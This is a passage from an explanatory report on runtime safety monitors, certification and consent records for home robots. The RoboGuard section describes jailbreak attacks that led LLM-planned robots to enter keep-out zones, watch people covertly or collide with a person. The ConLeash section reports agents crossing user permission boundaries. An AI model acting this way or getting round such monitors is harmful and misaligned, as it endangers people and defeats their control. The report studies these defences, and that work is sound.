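At 16:02 the proof no longer applies, although it contains no mistake. A monitor that checked only the recorded temperature would detect no problem, because the robot took its last measurement in the kitchen. The monitor that checks the proof's assumptions can switch to the fallback, which brings the robot gently to a halt and measures the load again.

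If the visitor had put down a newspaper, the same assumption would have failed harmlessly. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet distinguish harmless violations from dangerous ones. If a violation occurred during testing, they would revise the assumptions and verify the robot again. The maker could, for example, allow the load to change at any time, but would then have to search a larger model and make the robot measure the load continuously. For violations after deployment, they suggest handing control to a person or a failsafe system, or having the system reason about whether it is still safe.

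In 2008 John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed a broader version of this called *runtime certification*. Traditional certification requires that the finished system be available to inspect, but an adaptive system may change after the inspection. Rushby suggested basing certification on an explicit argument that links safety goals to evidence, and letting monitors supply some of that evidence during operation. For the care robot, the proof would show that it carries hot loads slowly provided its load changes only while it is at rest, and the monitor would check whether that condition holds.

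Under this scheme, part of the argument would lapse when the visitor put down the mug and resume after the robot had measured the tea. But a European type-examination certificate covers every robot of the same model, and events in one hallway do not suspend it. A maker could still include such an argument and a description of the monitor in the technical file.

### Generating monitors from contracts

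A monitor is more trustworthy if it checks the same property that somebody verified before sale. Luckcuck and colleagues write a *contract* for each important part of a robot's software, stating what that part assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. Their tool, VANDA, automatically translates the guarantees into monitors.

The contracts can be chained. If A stands for an assumption, G for a guarantee, the double arrow for "implies" and ◇ for "eventually", the rule for two parts is:

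from A₁ ⇒ ◇G₁, G₁ ⇒ A₂ and A₂ ⇒ ◇G₂, conclude A₁ ⇒ ◇G₂

For example, Ms A's speech software might assume a clear recording and guarantee a correct record of her permission. The route planner might assume a correct record and guarantee a route through permitted rooms. Together, they guarantee that a clear recording eventually leads to a permitted route. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so the robot could meet this guarantee and still fail the timing condition. Luckcuck and colleagues leave deadlines to a later stage of development.

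They tried the method on a simulated rover inspecting 12 points in a nuclear waste store. They used model checking to verify the program that makes decisions and a handwritten proof for the one that classifies radiation. For navigation they ran 47 simulations, in which the rover stopped 21.4 centimetres from its target on average and 43 centimetres away at worst. They accepted this because the average was within their tolerance of 25 centimetres, but the worst run exceeded it, so a part that meets its contract on average still needs a monitor.

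Over 30 runs, the generated monitors added a negligible delay, though they only logged events and did not intervene. Automatic translation also avoids the mistakes people make when they rewrite a rule by hand, provided the translator is correct. Fisher and colleagues list trust in verification tools among the open problems for regulators.

### What the monitor itself must pass

Annex II of the European Union's Machinery Regulation lists "software ensuring safety functions" as a safety component. The Regulation's definition also requires that a safety component be placed on the market independently. A monitor that a specialist firm sells to robot makers can therefore be a safety component with its own conformity assessment. If the robot's maker writes the monitor and builds it in, the robot's assessment covers it.

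A safety monitor has to meet demanding requirements, such as withstanding reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command, so a robot should stop if its safety monitor crashes.

| Monitor | Does it perform a safety function? | Who assesses it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program that slows the arm near people, built in by the robot's maker | Yes | The maker, as part of the robot |
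| The same program in a logic unit sold separately | Yes | The unit's maker, if it follows standards or specifications covering all the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Self-evolving program that does the same job by machine learning | Yes | A notified body |
| Fixed program that keeps the robot out of Ms A's bedroom | Probably not | Nobody has to assess whether it enforces her ban |

The bedroom monitor probably performs no safety function, because a robot entering an empty bedroom normally poses no risk to anyone's health. The Regulation's health and safety requirements generally apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, so its requirement that self-evolving robots stay within their defined movement space probably doesn't cover the bedroom.

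The assessor would still have to consider whether the bedroom monitor creates a hazard, for instance by halting a robot that is carrying soup. That assessment would cover whether the robot stops safely, but not whether it stops at the doors Ms A chose.

If the forbidden door led to a steep staircase, the same program could perform a safety function, because the robot might fall on someone. When the maker sells the robot, it doesn't know which doors a customer will forbid, or why. A practical solution would be to build a single no-go mechanism, certify it to the level that a staircase requires, and let Ms A use it for her bedroom as well. The mechanism enforcing her ban would then have been assessed, even though the law doesn't require this for a bedroom. This would work for places, but permission to open a letter has no obvious counterpart in safety engineering.

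Some of the requirements for monitors that use AI do not exist yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the July amendment that left high-risk AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation, instructs the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for AI safety components.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the Commission has until August 2028 to add the requirements, while the AI Act's obligations on matters such as data governance no longer apply to these components. Writing for the European trade union movement, they imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. In their example, nobody can establish afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

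Their criticism is somewhat weaker for self-evolving systems, because a notified body still has to examine them. It is more serious for networks that the maker trains and then freezes. If "self-evolving" turns out to exclude such networks, the maker may be able to assess them itself, without a notified body or the AI-specific requirements.

### A verified monitor with an unverified sensor

The main technical objection to relying on a verified monitor is that the proof may not cover sensor errors. Luckcuck and colleagues proved that their radiation program reports green below a level of 120, orange from 120 and red from 250, but the proof assumes the program's input is the true radiation level. If a faulty sensor reads 100 where the level is 300, the program reports green without violating the proof.

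The same problem could arise at Ms A's bedroom. Suppose the monitor steps in when the position sensor puts the robot 40 centimetres from the door, but the robot is actually 30 centimetres closer. It needs 27.5 centimetres to stop and has only 10, so it ends up 17.5 centimetres inside the room. VANDA's monitors would not necessarily identify the cause, because they check the software's guarantees and not its assumptions about the environment. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest adding monitors for those assumptions.

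Supporters of small monitors can reply that a monitor often needs much less information than the controller. The robot has to recognise hundreds of objects to tidy a table, but it only has to detect one doorway to stay out of the bedroom. The maker could put a detector under the robot and supply a magnetic strip to be laid on the hallway floor at least 40 centimetres before the door. An engineer could test thousands of crossings and make the robot stop whenever the detector failed its self-test.

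A second sensor of a different kind would help further. If each sensor missed one crossing in a thousand, and the misses were independent, both would miss the same crossing one time in a million. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because one power fault could disable both sensors.

This reply is convincing for doors, speeds and temperatures, but much less so for who owns a yoghurt or what Ms A meant by something she said, which a magnetic strip can't detect. To judge those, the monitor may have to use the same learned perception as the controller it is supposed to check, and a perception error would then mislead both.

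## Whether a recorded consent is still the person's consent

The monitor in Ms A's robot could only compare the robot's actions with a record of her consent, even if the robot heard every word correctly and the monitor detected every doorway. The case for checking consent at runtime therefore depends on that record staying close to what Ms A agreed to and still wants, unlike the case for a force limit.

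### Where the record and the person come apart

Suppose Ms A tells the robot to keep the place tidy. In Haklidir's version of this case, the system rates the instruction's ambiguity at about 0.8 out of 1, halts before throwing anything away and lists the items it plans to discard. That safeguard covers irreversible actions, but moving photographs would presumably count as reversible, as moving a cup does. If Ms A has spread her photographs across the table to sort them, and the software interprets "tidy" as putting them back in their boxes, the robot will undo an afternoon's work and the monitor will find that every step matched the record.

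Sometimes a robot acts without any instruction. Ms A holds out her arm for her cardigan every morning, so one morning the robot starts dressing her without waiting. Haklidir uses the term consent *fabrication* for a delegation chain that starts from a guess like this. The CoRVE record has no field for how the robot obtained a permission, so robots further along the chain can't distinguish a guess from a spoken "yes". A developer could easily add this field, and the monitor could then block a robot from touching anyone based on an inference, but it still couldn't check whether the inference was right.

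Pressure is harder to detect. A worker who agrees to share a bench with a robot arm because she fears losing shifts produces the same consent event as a colleague who is glad of the help. Haklidir acknowledges that CoRVE cannot detect coercion. A monitor could pick up circumstantial signs, such as a carer answering for Ms A. An employer's system could count refusals, and if none of the 200 workers had refused, somebody should find out whether they felt able to. But the count wouldn't identify which workers had felt pressured, and a robot that listened for pressure at home would record private conversations.

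A person with dementia may agree sincerely without understanding the question. A monitor could detect an inconsistency, as when Ms A lets the robot into her bedroom at 15:00 and asks at 15:20 who let it in, but the inconsistency wouldn't show whether she had lost the capacity to decide or had just forgotten.

The usual rule that the most recent terms take priority when instructions conflict, which Apeiron and colleagues assume, is also doubtful here. It suits most adults, but if Ms A banned the robot from her bedroom while she was well and now invites it in every afternoon, her invitation counts as consent under this rule. Giving priority to the oldest terms would be worse, because she could never refuse anything she had once allowed. A designer could have the robot accept every refusal immediately and have a trusted person confirm new permissions, though this would give that person a lot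 of power over her.

A visitor has no consent record. A camera can show that there are more people in the kitchen than records, but to identify who lacks one, the robot would probably have to recognise faces, which means collecting sensitive data about someone who never agreed to it. The camera would also miss people who are out, such as the flatmate whose letters are on the table.

When members of a household disagree, a monitor can detect that two records conflict. But if Ms A wants the robot in the hallway at night and her flatmate doesn't, neither record establishes who has the right to decide. Consumer products often resolve such conflicts by giving some users more authority than others. Ring, which sells home security cameras, lets users with limited access watch live video but allows only owners to delete recordings. A robot with the same system would let whoever set up the account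 make the final decision.

### Models in which consent can change

The consent model that Apeiron and colleagues propose for software agents comes with four algorithms. One finds out whom to ask, by looking up the owner of whatever the action affects. Another makes the request: the agent states its goal, and the two sides either agree on terms or leave the matter there. A third combines these steps into a yes or no before the agent acts. The last one monitors active consents by running through four checks in order:

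| Check | New state of the consent | Ms A's medicine errand |
|---|---|---|
| The permission has expired unused | Unrealised | 20:00 passes and the robot never opened the bathroom cabinet |
| The agent has broken a term | Violated | The robot opens the cabinet but brings no medicine |
| The agent has met every term | Honoured | The robot brings the medicine |
| Someone has stated a withdrawal | Renegotiate | Ms A says she will fetch it herself |

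Under the second row, a robot that opened the cabinet only to make an inventory would be in violation. But read literally, the model's definition counts a commitment as broken whenever the action has happened and the goal has not yet followed. The robot would therefore be in violation the whole time it was carrying the pills down the hallway. Software that scans a photo and suggests a tag almost at once can ignore this problem, but a robot's commitment needs a deadline for achieving the goal.

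In this model, withdrawing consent takes an outward act, so Ms A's consent stays active if she changes her mind and keeps quiet. Apeiron and colleagues argue that silent changes would let one side accuse the other of breaking terms it had never heard of. That is fair to the robot's operator, but a record that is correct under the model may no longer reflect what Ms A wants. The researchers worked through nine cases based on Facebook's photo tagging, but have not yet built the model into a working system or tried it with users.

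A change of mind may also apply to what the robot has already done or collected. *Consent verification monitoring* (Robol, Breaux and colleagues, 2022) addresses this for personal data. Suppose the robot filmed Ms A's bedroom while fetching her glasses, and she then withdraws her permission. If the withdrawal is *non-retroactive*, the robot may not film the room again but may go on using the old footage. If it is *retroactive*, the robot may not use the old footage either, but deleting that footage would take a separate request.

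Robol and colleagues read the GDPR as allowing organisations to choose the non-retroactive kind. This reading is hard to reconcile with the rule that an organisation must stop processing when a person withdraws consent, unless it has another legal ground.

The framework keeps the whole history of grants and withdrawals, so it can show what Ms A allowed at 14:01 even if she withdrew permission at 14:04. It can check a request for data in advance and refuse it if it isn't permitted, or search the logs of trusted services for violations afterwards. In simulations, the checks scaled well enough for use at runtime.

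The choice between the two kinds of withdrawal also applies to a robot's maps and recordings. Checking consent beforehand applies to any action that a monitor can block. Ms A could search the logs to find out which robot threw away her yoghurt, but that would not undo the loss.

### Getting a "stop" to every robot

Suppose Ms A has allowed delegation, and the care robot has passed the tidying to the kitchen robot, which has passed the rubbish to the waste robot. She then calls out "stop". Haklidir describes reliable, timely withdrawal of consent across such a chain as an open engineering challenge.

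The obvious method is to relay the message from the care robot through the kitchen robot to the waste robot. If the care robot takes half a second to register the word and each handoff adds another half-second, the waste robot receives the message after 1.5 seconds. Braking takes another half-second, which uses up the two seconds her stop rule allows. One lost message would break the rule. If the kitchen robot has a flat battery, the message never reaches the waste robot.

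Designers of distributed computer systems often handle this kind of problem with a *lease*, a permission that expires unless it is renewed. The waste robot's permission could last for one second, with a shared consent record renewing it every half-second. Once the record registers the withdrawal, the renewals stop. If the clocks agree, the waste robot starts braking within a second and stands still within 1.5 seconds, even if the Wi-Fi has failed. However, every Wi-Fi failure of more than a second would also stop the robots, even when nobody had asked them to stop. Leases can be much longer where speed matters less. Ring, for example, removes an installer's access to a customer's devices after 48 hours.

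Somebody also has to decide which consent has ended. Robol and colleagues warn that revoking consent for one service can disrupt another that the person still wants, if the system does not separate overlapping consents. Ms A may want the tidying to end and her medicine to arrive as usual, but a person who shouts "stop" at a robot is unlikely to say which service they mean. The robots should probably all halt safely, then ask her what she meant.

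Each delegated permission also needs a link to the permission it came from. In Apeiron and colleagues' model, a consent has one giver and one receiver, so ending the consent between Ms A and the care robot does not by itself cancel what the care robot arranged with the others.

### Asking again after an update

A robot can change while Ms A's wishes stay the same. The company 1X sells a home humanoid called NEO that "grows in abilities with every software update", according to its launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). Someone who let the robot tidy the kitchen last month may not want that permission to still apply once it has learned to open drawers.

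*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a rule for when consent must be renewed, also for software agents. Before one agent uses another's services, it goes through the terms and records whether it understands and accepts each clause. The record includes a fingerprint of the agent's AI model, tools and settings. If the fingerprint or the terms change, or if the agent starts working for someone else, it must consent again before using the service.

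Kadaboina used a model checker to test nine properties of this life cycle, and all nine held. One is that an agent must renew consent before using a service whose fingerprint has changed. The search covered every history with up to three versions of the terms, two capability changes and four recorded checks per consent, but it does not prove anything about longer histories. In a demonstration with two agents, the system blocked a request to analyse data for behavioural profiling and allowed one for statistics.

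The basic idea carries over well, because a robot's maker knows when it has released an update. Three details would have to change:

- In Anumati, the agent renews the consent on behalf of the person it works for. A robot that approved its own new abilities would defeat the purpose, so the question has to go to Ms A.
- The agent reports its own fingerprint, and the other side cannot verify it. A robot's maker could sign the fingerprint of each software version, so that at least the maker vouches for it.
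- Kadaboina leaves open whether an agent may finish a task that is already under way. A robot could avoid the problem by installing updates only while docked.

Anumati also requires the same renewal of consent for every change of fingerprint, whether the change is new wording in the robot's instructions or a new ability to lift people. If 1X released an update every week, an owner would have to renew consent 52 times a year.

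### Why people stop reading the questions

People who see too many requests approve them out of habit, which researchers call consent fatigue. Kadaboina built a system that made customers of a technology company accept each new version of its terms. The records proved who had accepted which version, but the median customer spent less than four seconds on the screen.

The habit of saying yes without thinking is fairly reasonable. If a robot asks Ms A 40 questions a day and she would refuse one in 200, she can say yes for about five days before a careless answer matters. The log will still look exemplary, with a time-stamped approval before every action. Asking her more often therefore makes the record look better but makes it weaker evidence of what she wants.

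*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a tool meant to reduce the number of permission questions users get from software agents that handle things like files and email. When an agent wants to search a folder, the user can approve that search alone or set a wider boundary, such as everything in the parent folder. ConLeash describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the agent does with it. An action within an approved boundary on all four counts goes ahead without a question, and any other action prompts a new one. Users can also set bans in ordinary language, and later approvals don't override them.

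In tests on 984 mostly synthetic task histories, ConLeash let 98.3 per cent of harmless actions through without asking and caught 99.4 per cent of those that went too far. In a replay of 50 real work sessions from six software developers, it detected 278 of the 291 times agents had crossed a boundary. An existing mode in which an AI model judges the risk of each action detected six, and blanket "always allow" permissions detected none.

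In a separate study, 16 people used both ConLeash and ordinary prompts, and 15 preferred ConLeash. Beforehand, 13 had reported using "always allow" to make prompts go away, and only three had reported reading prompts carefully. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3 per cent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 per cent with ordinary prompts, but each lasting permission under ConLeash had a boundary.

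These results are encouraging about fatigue, but they are weaker evidence that the boundaries match what people want. Li and colleagues labelled the crossings using their own definition of a boundary, and did not ask the six developers which of the 291 actions they would have refused. The 278 detections therefore show that the tool reliably applies the researchers' definition.

Much of ConLeash's design would suit a robot. When the robot asks to wipe the kitchen table, Ms A could give permission for this table, all kitchen surfaces or every surface in the flat. If an agent compresses a private file, ConLeash gives the archive the same "sensitive" label, so the agent can't get around a ban by emailing the archive. Similarly, if the robot puts the flatmate's letter in a cardboard box, the ban on throwing the letter away should also apply to the box.

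Other parts of ConLeash would need more work. It can't express "allow for today", and Ms A's permissions depend on the time of day. Participants wrote 48 bans, and ConLeash couldn't turn three of them into rules because they were too vague. One of the three was "don't touch my photos", which Ms A might tell her robot. Checking the rules takes only 8.2 milliseconds, but interpreting an action takes 4.69 seconds. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel 2.3 metres in that time, so it would have to interpret common actions in advance or wait before starting.

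### What buyers of a home robot can control

NEO is one of the closest products on the market to Ms A's robot, and its owners have to think about consent to a human operator as well as to software. 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, describes NEO as autonomous by default, with a company "Expert" who can guide it through unfamiliar chores at times the owner schedules. In October 2026 the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра described the robot as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*).

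According to The Jerusalem Post, operators cannot take over NEO without the owner's approval, and owners can define no-go zones and have the software blur people. Ynetnews' *NEO* mentions bedrooms and bathrooms as possible no-go zones, but describes the zones as places the robot may not enter *under remote control*, which leaves open whether they also apply when it works by itself.

1X's launch statement covers the scheduling of Experts but does not mention off-limits areas. The company's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers its website and orders, not the robot's cameras, remote operators or other people in the home. Owners may receive separate terms, but a flatmate could not learn from this policy what an operator can see.

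These controls amount to a simple consent record, with time windows, excluded places and approval for each operator session. The owner sets nearly all of them. Ynetnews reports that 1X promises to blur anyone who does not wish to appear on video, but a visitor would have to know that somebody might be watching and then find a way to object.

The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, presents privacy as a sliding scale on which NEO works better the more data its owner gives up, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. This may well be true of a robot that learns from data, but it also means that the robot works less well for an owner who refuses to share data. Someone who relies on it to get through the day may not feel free to refuse.

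### Studies that would test the records

Nobody has measured how well a robot's consent record matches the wishes of the people it affects. The simplest study would have people instruct a robot in their own homes while software writes the record. The next day, researchers would show them clips of possible actions and ask which they had allowed, without revealing what the record permits. The important actions are those the record allows but the person rejects, because a monitor would let them through.

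If the true share of such actions were about 5 per cent, estimating it to within 2 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence would take

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456

independent judgements of actions that the record allows. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, so a real study would need more.

Researchers could repeat the questions after an hour, a day and a month, and vary how much the kitchen had changed in between. This would show whether consent fades with time, as Haklidir's score assumes, or persists until something changes, as in Apeiron and colleagues' model.

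Researchers could measure fatigue by asking participants beforehand what they would refuse, then mixing those requests in with routine ones and counting how many the participants approve at five, 20 and 50 questions a day. To test withdrawal, they could let participants call "stop" whenever they choose while several robots are working, then time how long the last robot takes to halt and check whether the right things stopped.

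Studying pressure and disagreement would require private interviews. A worker could answer once with a supervisor present and again alone, with a guarantee that the employer will never see the second answer. Flatmates could judge the same clips separately. The samples would also have to include people with dementia and their carers. Li and colleagues recruited their 16 participants through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and all of them already used AI agents, so even a very good result from them would reveal little about Ms A.

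## What a monitor catches and misses in an open environment

Even if Ms A's consent record is perfect, the monitor still has to detect when the robot departs from it, in a flat where people move chairs and mugs and leave doors half open. Engineers call this an open environment, meaning that the robot's designers could not list in advance all the people, objects and events in it.

The most direct experiment on this problem is in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. Qin and colleagues put a "governance layer" between the software that plans a robot's actions and the software that moves it. The planner cannot move the arm itself. It has to request a named capability, such as grasping an object, and each capability comes with a list of the permissions it needs, its level of risk and the settings in which the robot may use it. The layer then works in stages:

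- *Admission* checks that the capability exists and that the robot has permission to use it in this setting.
- *Policy checking* compares the particular request with rules on matters such as force, speed and place. It can allow the request, change it, refuse it or refer it to a person.
- *Watching* continues while the robot acts, in case a permitted action turns into a violation.
- *Intervention* can pause or stop the robot, return it to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person.

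The researchers compared this layer with five alternatives on a simulated robot arm on a wheeled base, running 1,000 trials per method. Half the trials contained an unauthorised request, such as one to enter a forbidden zone. In the other half, the robot began a permitted action and the researchers then introduced a violation, such as a person coming too close.

| Method | Unauthorised requests intercepted | Violations detected during execution | Unsafe continuation |
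|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed rules, checked beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Safety checks inside each capability | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% |
| Filter modelled on AutoRT, which screens tasks against a written "constitution" | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Two-stage check modelled on RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% |

Before execution, the new layer did no better than the two filters, because all three used the same admission and policy checks. It did better once the robot had started moving. The filters had no component to monitor the robot during execution, so the design of the comparison guaranteed that they would score zero at that stage.

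The 61.3 per cent figure largely reflects numbers the researchers chose, so it does not show how often real sensors would notice a violation. The simulation gave the monitor a *sensitivity*, the probability of noticing a violation on a single check, and drew at random whether it noticed. No camera had to find a person, and no position sensor had to locate a doorway. The sensitivities in the four simulated settings were 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.60.

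Qin and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the experiment at sensitivities from 0 to 1. The detection rate rose from 0 to 96.4 per cent, which they take as evidence of a real trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. But these results include no false alarms, so the highest sensitivity looks best on every measure reported.

At a uniform sensitivity of 0.6, the watcher detected only 46.9 per cent of violations, although the average sensitivity was the same as before. This is probably because it responds to people coming too close only where the sensitivity is above 0.7, so at 0.6 it missed these incidents everywhere. In the main experiment, only the setting that robots shared with people was above the threshold. That setting had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a quarter of the trials, so the expected detection rate for these incidents was 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5 per cent, close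 to the actual 24.8 per cent. The watcher detected 50.3 per cent of entries into forbidden zones, the violation closest to Ms A's bedroom rule.

The experiment illustrates that a check completed before the robot starts moving cannot respond if a visitor then steps into the robot's path. How much a monitor would help depends on its sensors, which would need to be tested on physical robots.

### Checking plans before the robot moves

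RoboGuard, introduced in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), has run on a physical robot. It is meant for robots whose plans come from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such a model can follow a malicious instruction or make a mistake.

RoboGuard starts from general rules, which in the tests were to respect privacy, not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A separate language model, shielded from the user's instructions, uses the robot's current map to translate these rules into temporal-logic constraints on particular places and objects. An automaton then checks the proposed plan against those constraints. If the plan breaks one, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that complies.

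The researchers tried to make the robot carry out seven harmful behaviours, including entering a keep-out zone, secretly watching someone and colliding with a person. The strongest attack prepared in advance succeeded in 92.3 per cent of simulated attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3 per cent with it. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded in 5.2 per cent. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks.

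On a physical Jackal, a wheeled robot about the size of a large suitcase, the same attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and in none of 35 attempts with it. The robot also completed all the safe tasks. This is a good result, but the test was small. The 35 attempts were seven behaviours in five wordings each, so they were not independent. Even if they had been, the result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 8 per cent.

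RoboGuard's failures in simulation came from the language model, not the automaton. The model wrote the wrong constraints, for instance by failing to recognise that somebody could use a hammer as a weapon. The tests used GPT-4o, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but RoboGuard would still depend on the map. In one physical test, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard generated no constraint and let the robot explore. It added the constraint once the mapping software found someone.

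RoboGuard can therefore update its rules as the robot learns about a building, which the simplified version in Qin and colleagues' comparison could not do during execution. But an updated rule can't protect a visitor standing behind Ms A's kitchen door until a sensor detects them. Until then, the visitor depends on limits that apply everywhere, such as a low maximum speed.

### What monitors have caught on physical robots

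Other tests from autumn 2026 come closer to measuring what a monitor can detect during a movement. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes monitors that read activity inside the neural network controlling the robot. *ReAP* (2026) combines a detector that follows the camera images with a predictor that evaluates each short sequence of movements before the robot makes it. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built at Siemens that needs only the instruction and the camera images.

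| Monitor | Physical task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* | A task at a stove | Caught 8 of 11 failures, with 1 false alarm in 8 successful attempts |
| The same approach | A task with two cups | Caught 8 of 14 failures, with 1 false alarm |
| *ReAP* | Folding cloth, stacking plates, picking up cubes | Balanced accuracy of 80.4%, averaging performance on failures and successes |
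| Ajith and colleagues | Packing reels | The whole system completed 35 of 40 trials, with no false triggers of its recovery routine |

These monitors can give useful warning. On the stove task, the alarm typically came two seconds before the human operator stopped the attempt, which is enough time for many robots to brake. But the samples are small, and catching 8 of 11 failures is compatible with a true detection rate between about 39 and 94 per cent.

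The cup task also shows that misses can cluster. The monitor raised the alarm all six times the robot failed on the second cup, but missed all four failures on the first cup. Those four attempts ended before the robot reached any situation the monitor had learned to judge. An average detection rate of 57 per cent does not show this pattern.

Ajith and colleagues note that failures are hard for a monitor to learn partly because robot recordings mostly show things going well, and somebody has to label the exceptions frame by frame. With 52 labelled recordings, their monitor identified the current phase of a task, such as picking or placing, with 93.1 per cent accuracy. Its average precision for failures, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, was only 45.9 per cent. Nearly doubling the number of recordings raised that to 72.0 per cent. Recordings of a robot entering a forbidden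 bedroom would presumably be rarer than recordings of these task failures.

All three projects looked for failed tasks, such as a missed grasp, and none checked whether the robot had permission. A robot that puts the flatmate's letters into a drawer without permission has still completed its task, so these monitors would not flag it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point about monitors of a robot's internal health, which may raise no alarm when the robot picks up the wrong cup.

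### What no observer can decide for every robot

Better sensors and more recordings would reduce these misses, but a mathematical argument from Utrecht University seems to threaten runtime checking whatever the sensors. In *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) prove that no observer can tell for every robot whether it will always obey a given rule, even by reading its program and watching it work. The proof applies to any "non-trivial" rule, which roughly means one that a robot has real options both to keep and to break.

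Their first proof assumes a robot with unlimited memory. The robot obeys the rule while it runs a calculation in the background, and starts breaking the rule if the calculation ever finishes. To know whether the robot will always obey, the observer must know whether the calculation will finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program.

The second proof also covers robots with limited memory. It concerns one robot sending instructions to another, but the idea is easier to explain with a robot at Ms A's bedroom door. Suppose a perfect checker could read any robot's program and predict whether the robot will go in. Somebody could then build a robot that runs the checker on its own program and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this robot, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

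Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that, under their assumptions, guarantees of legal or ethical behaviour are in general "not verifiable at runtime by any means". Their theorem concerns a checker that must give a correct yes-or-no answer for every possible robot. It does not rule out Ms A's four-state monitor for the bedroom rule, which has a much easier task. The monitor reads the events so far and may return "undecided" indefinitely. If the contrary robot enters without permission, the monitor detects the entry and returns "broken".

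The theorem does not rule out blocking either. The contrary robot defeats the checker by acting after the checker has made its prediction, whereas an enforcement monitor acts after the robot has issued a command. The robot can query the monitor beforehand and find that it blocks the command to enter the bedroom, but this does not help the robot get in as long as every command to the wheels passes through the monitor.

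Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest restricting the programs that robots may run, or avoiding the need to verify such properties. Certification can impose such a restriction by requiring a small, verified program to approve every route. The theorem justifies distrusting anyone who promises to predict the behaviour of arbitrary robots, but it is not an argument against including the monitor at the door.

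### When the monitor has the wrong picture

For a monitor in a flat, the more pressing limits come from the information it has. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses "silent failure" for cases in which a robot acts confidently on a wrong picture of the world while its software keeps running normally. One example from Or, who founded the company STATE16, is a warehouse robot that has to drive to a pallet.

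The robot travels at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react and can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a safety margin of 0.2 metres, it needs

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

to stop. Another pallet is hidden from view, so the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space, but an out-of-date map shows the aisle as free. A filter that looks for malicious instructions passes the request, since driving to a pallet is harmless. The motor controller trusts the map and accepts the speed. Every component works as designed, and the robot has too little room to stop.

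Or proposes checking whether the evidence is good enough for the action, and allowing a movement only if it would be safe under every plausible state of the world. In Ms A's hallway, the robot would treat the space behind a half-open door as if somebody might be standing there. This is sensible, but a robot that did it at every corner would be very slow to bring her medicine.

Some events barely register on any sensor. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated manipulation attempts that the robot had recorded as successes, some of them wrongly. A detector that used only the robot's readings of its own movement relied on speed differences of about one part in a thousand. A noiseless simulator reproduces these differences exactly, but a real robot's sensors would not pick them up. A detection rate from simulation may therefore depend on information that a robot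 in a real kitchen would not have.

At other times the sensors work well but the software misidentifies what they show. If the robot handles 20 letters a week and correctly recognises whose they are 95 per cent of the time, it will get one letter a week wrong on average. A monitor that shares the recognition software will miss all of these mistakes.

A monitor can enforce only the rules people have written, even if it recognises everything around it perfectly. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes rule checking as "structurally blind" to everything its engineers did not think of. The paper's system, SafeGate, uses a language model to list the possible hazards of each command, including effects on third parties who have not consented. It then matches each hazard to a library of human-written protective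 conditions. If the library has no match, SafeGate doesn't authorise the command and prompts the user to add a new entry.

This is an improvement because it turns some missing rules into questions. In a test of 230 commands, SafeGate accepted far fewer unsafe or defective ones than the systems it was compared with. But the language model still has to detect the hazard. If it detects no problem and no important information is missing, SafeGate authorises the command. When SafeGate detects a gap in the library, Ms A has to do a job that would normally go to a safety engineer.

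The flat and the robot also change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that validating a robot with one gripper, load, controller or workspace does not show that it is ready for another. A technician who fits softer gripper pads may improve the robot's hold on a glass but invalidate the force readings its monitor relies on. Fisher (2021) argues in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that all probabilistic models of real environments are wrong, often very wrong, and that nobody knows by how much.

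Fisher therefore objects to building a robot without constraining its decisions and then adding a monitor to flag bad behaviour. Fisher would rather the robot made decisions using explicit rules that engineers can verify beforehand, and used machine learning only for tasks such as recognising patterns. Fewer bad decisions would then reach the monitor, but a verified decision can still be wrong if the robot misidentifies an object, such as a cup.

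### A digital twin on a bumpy floor

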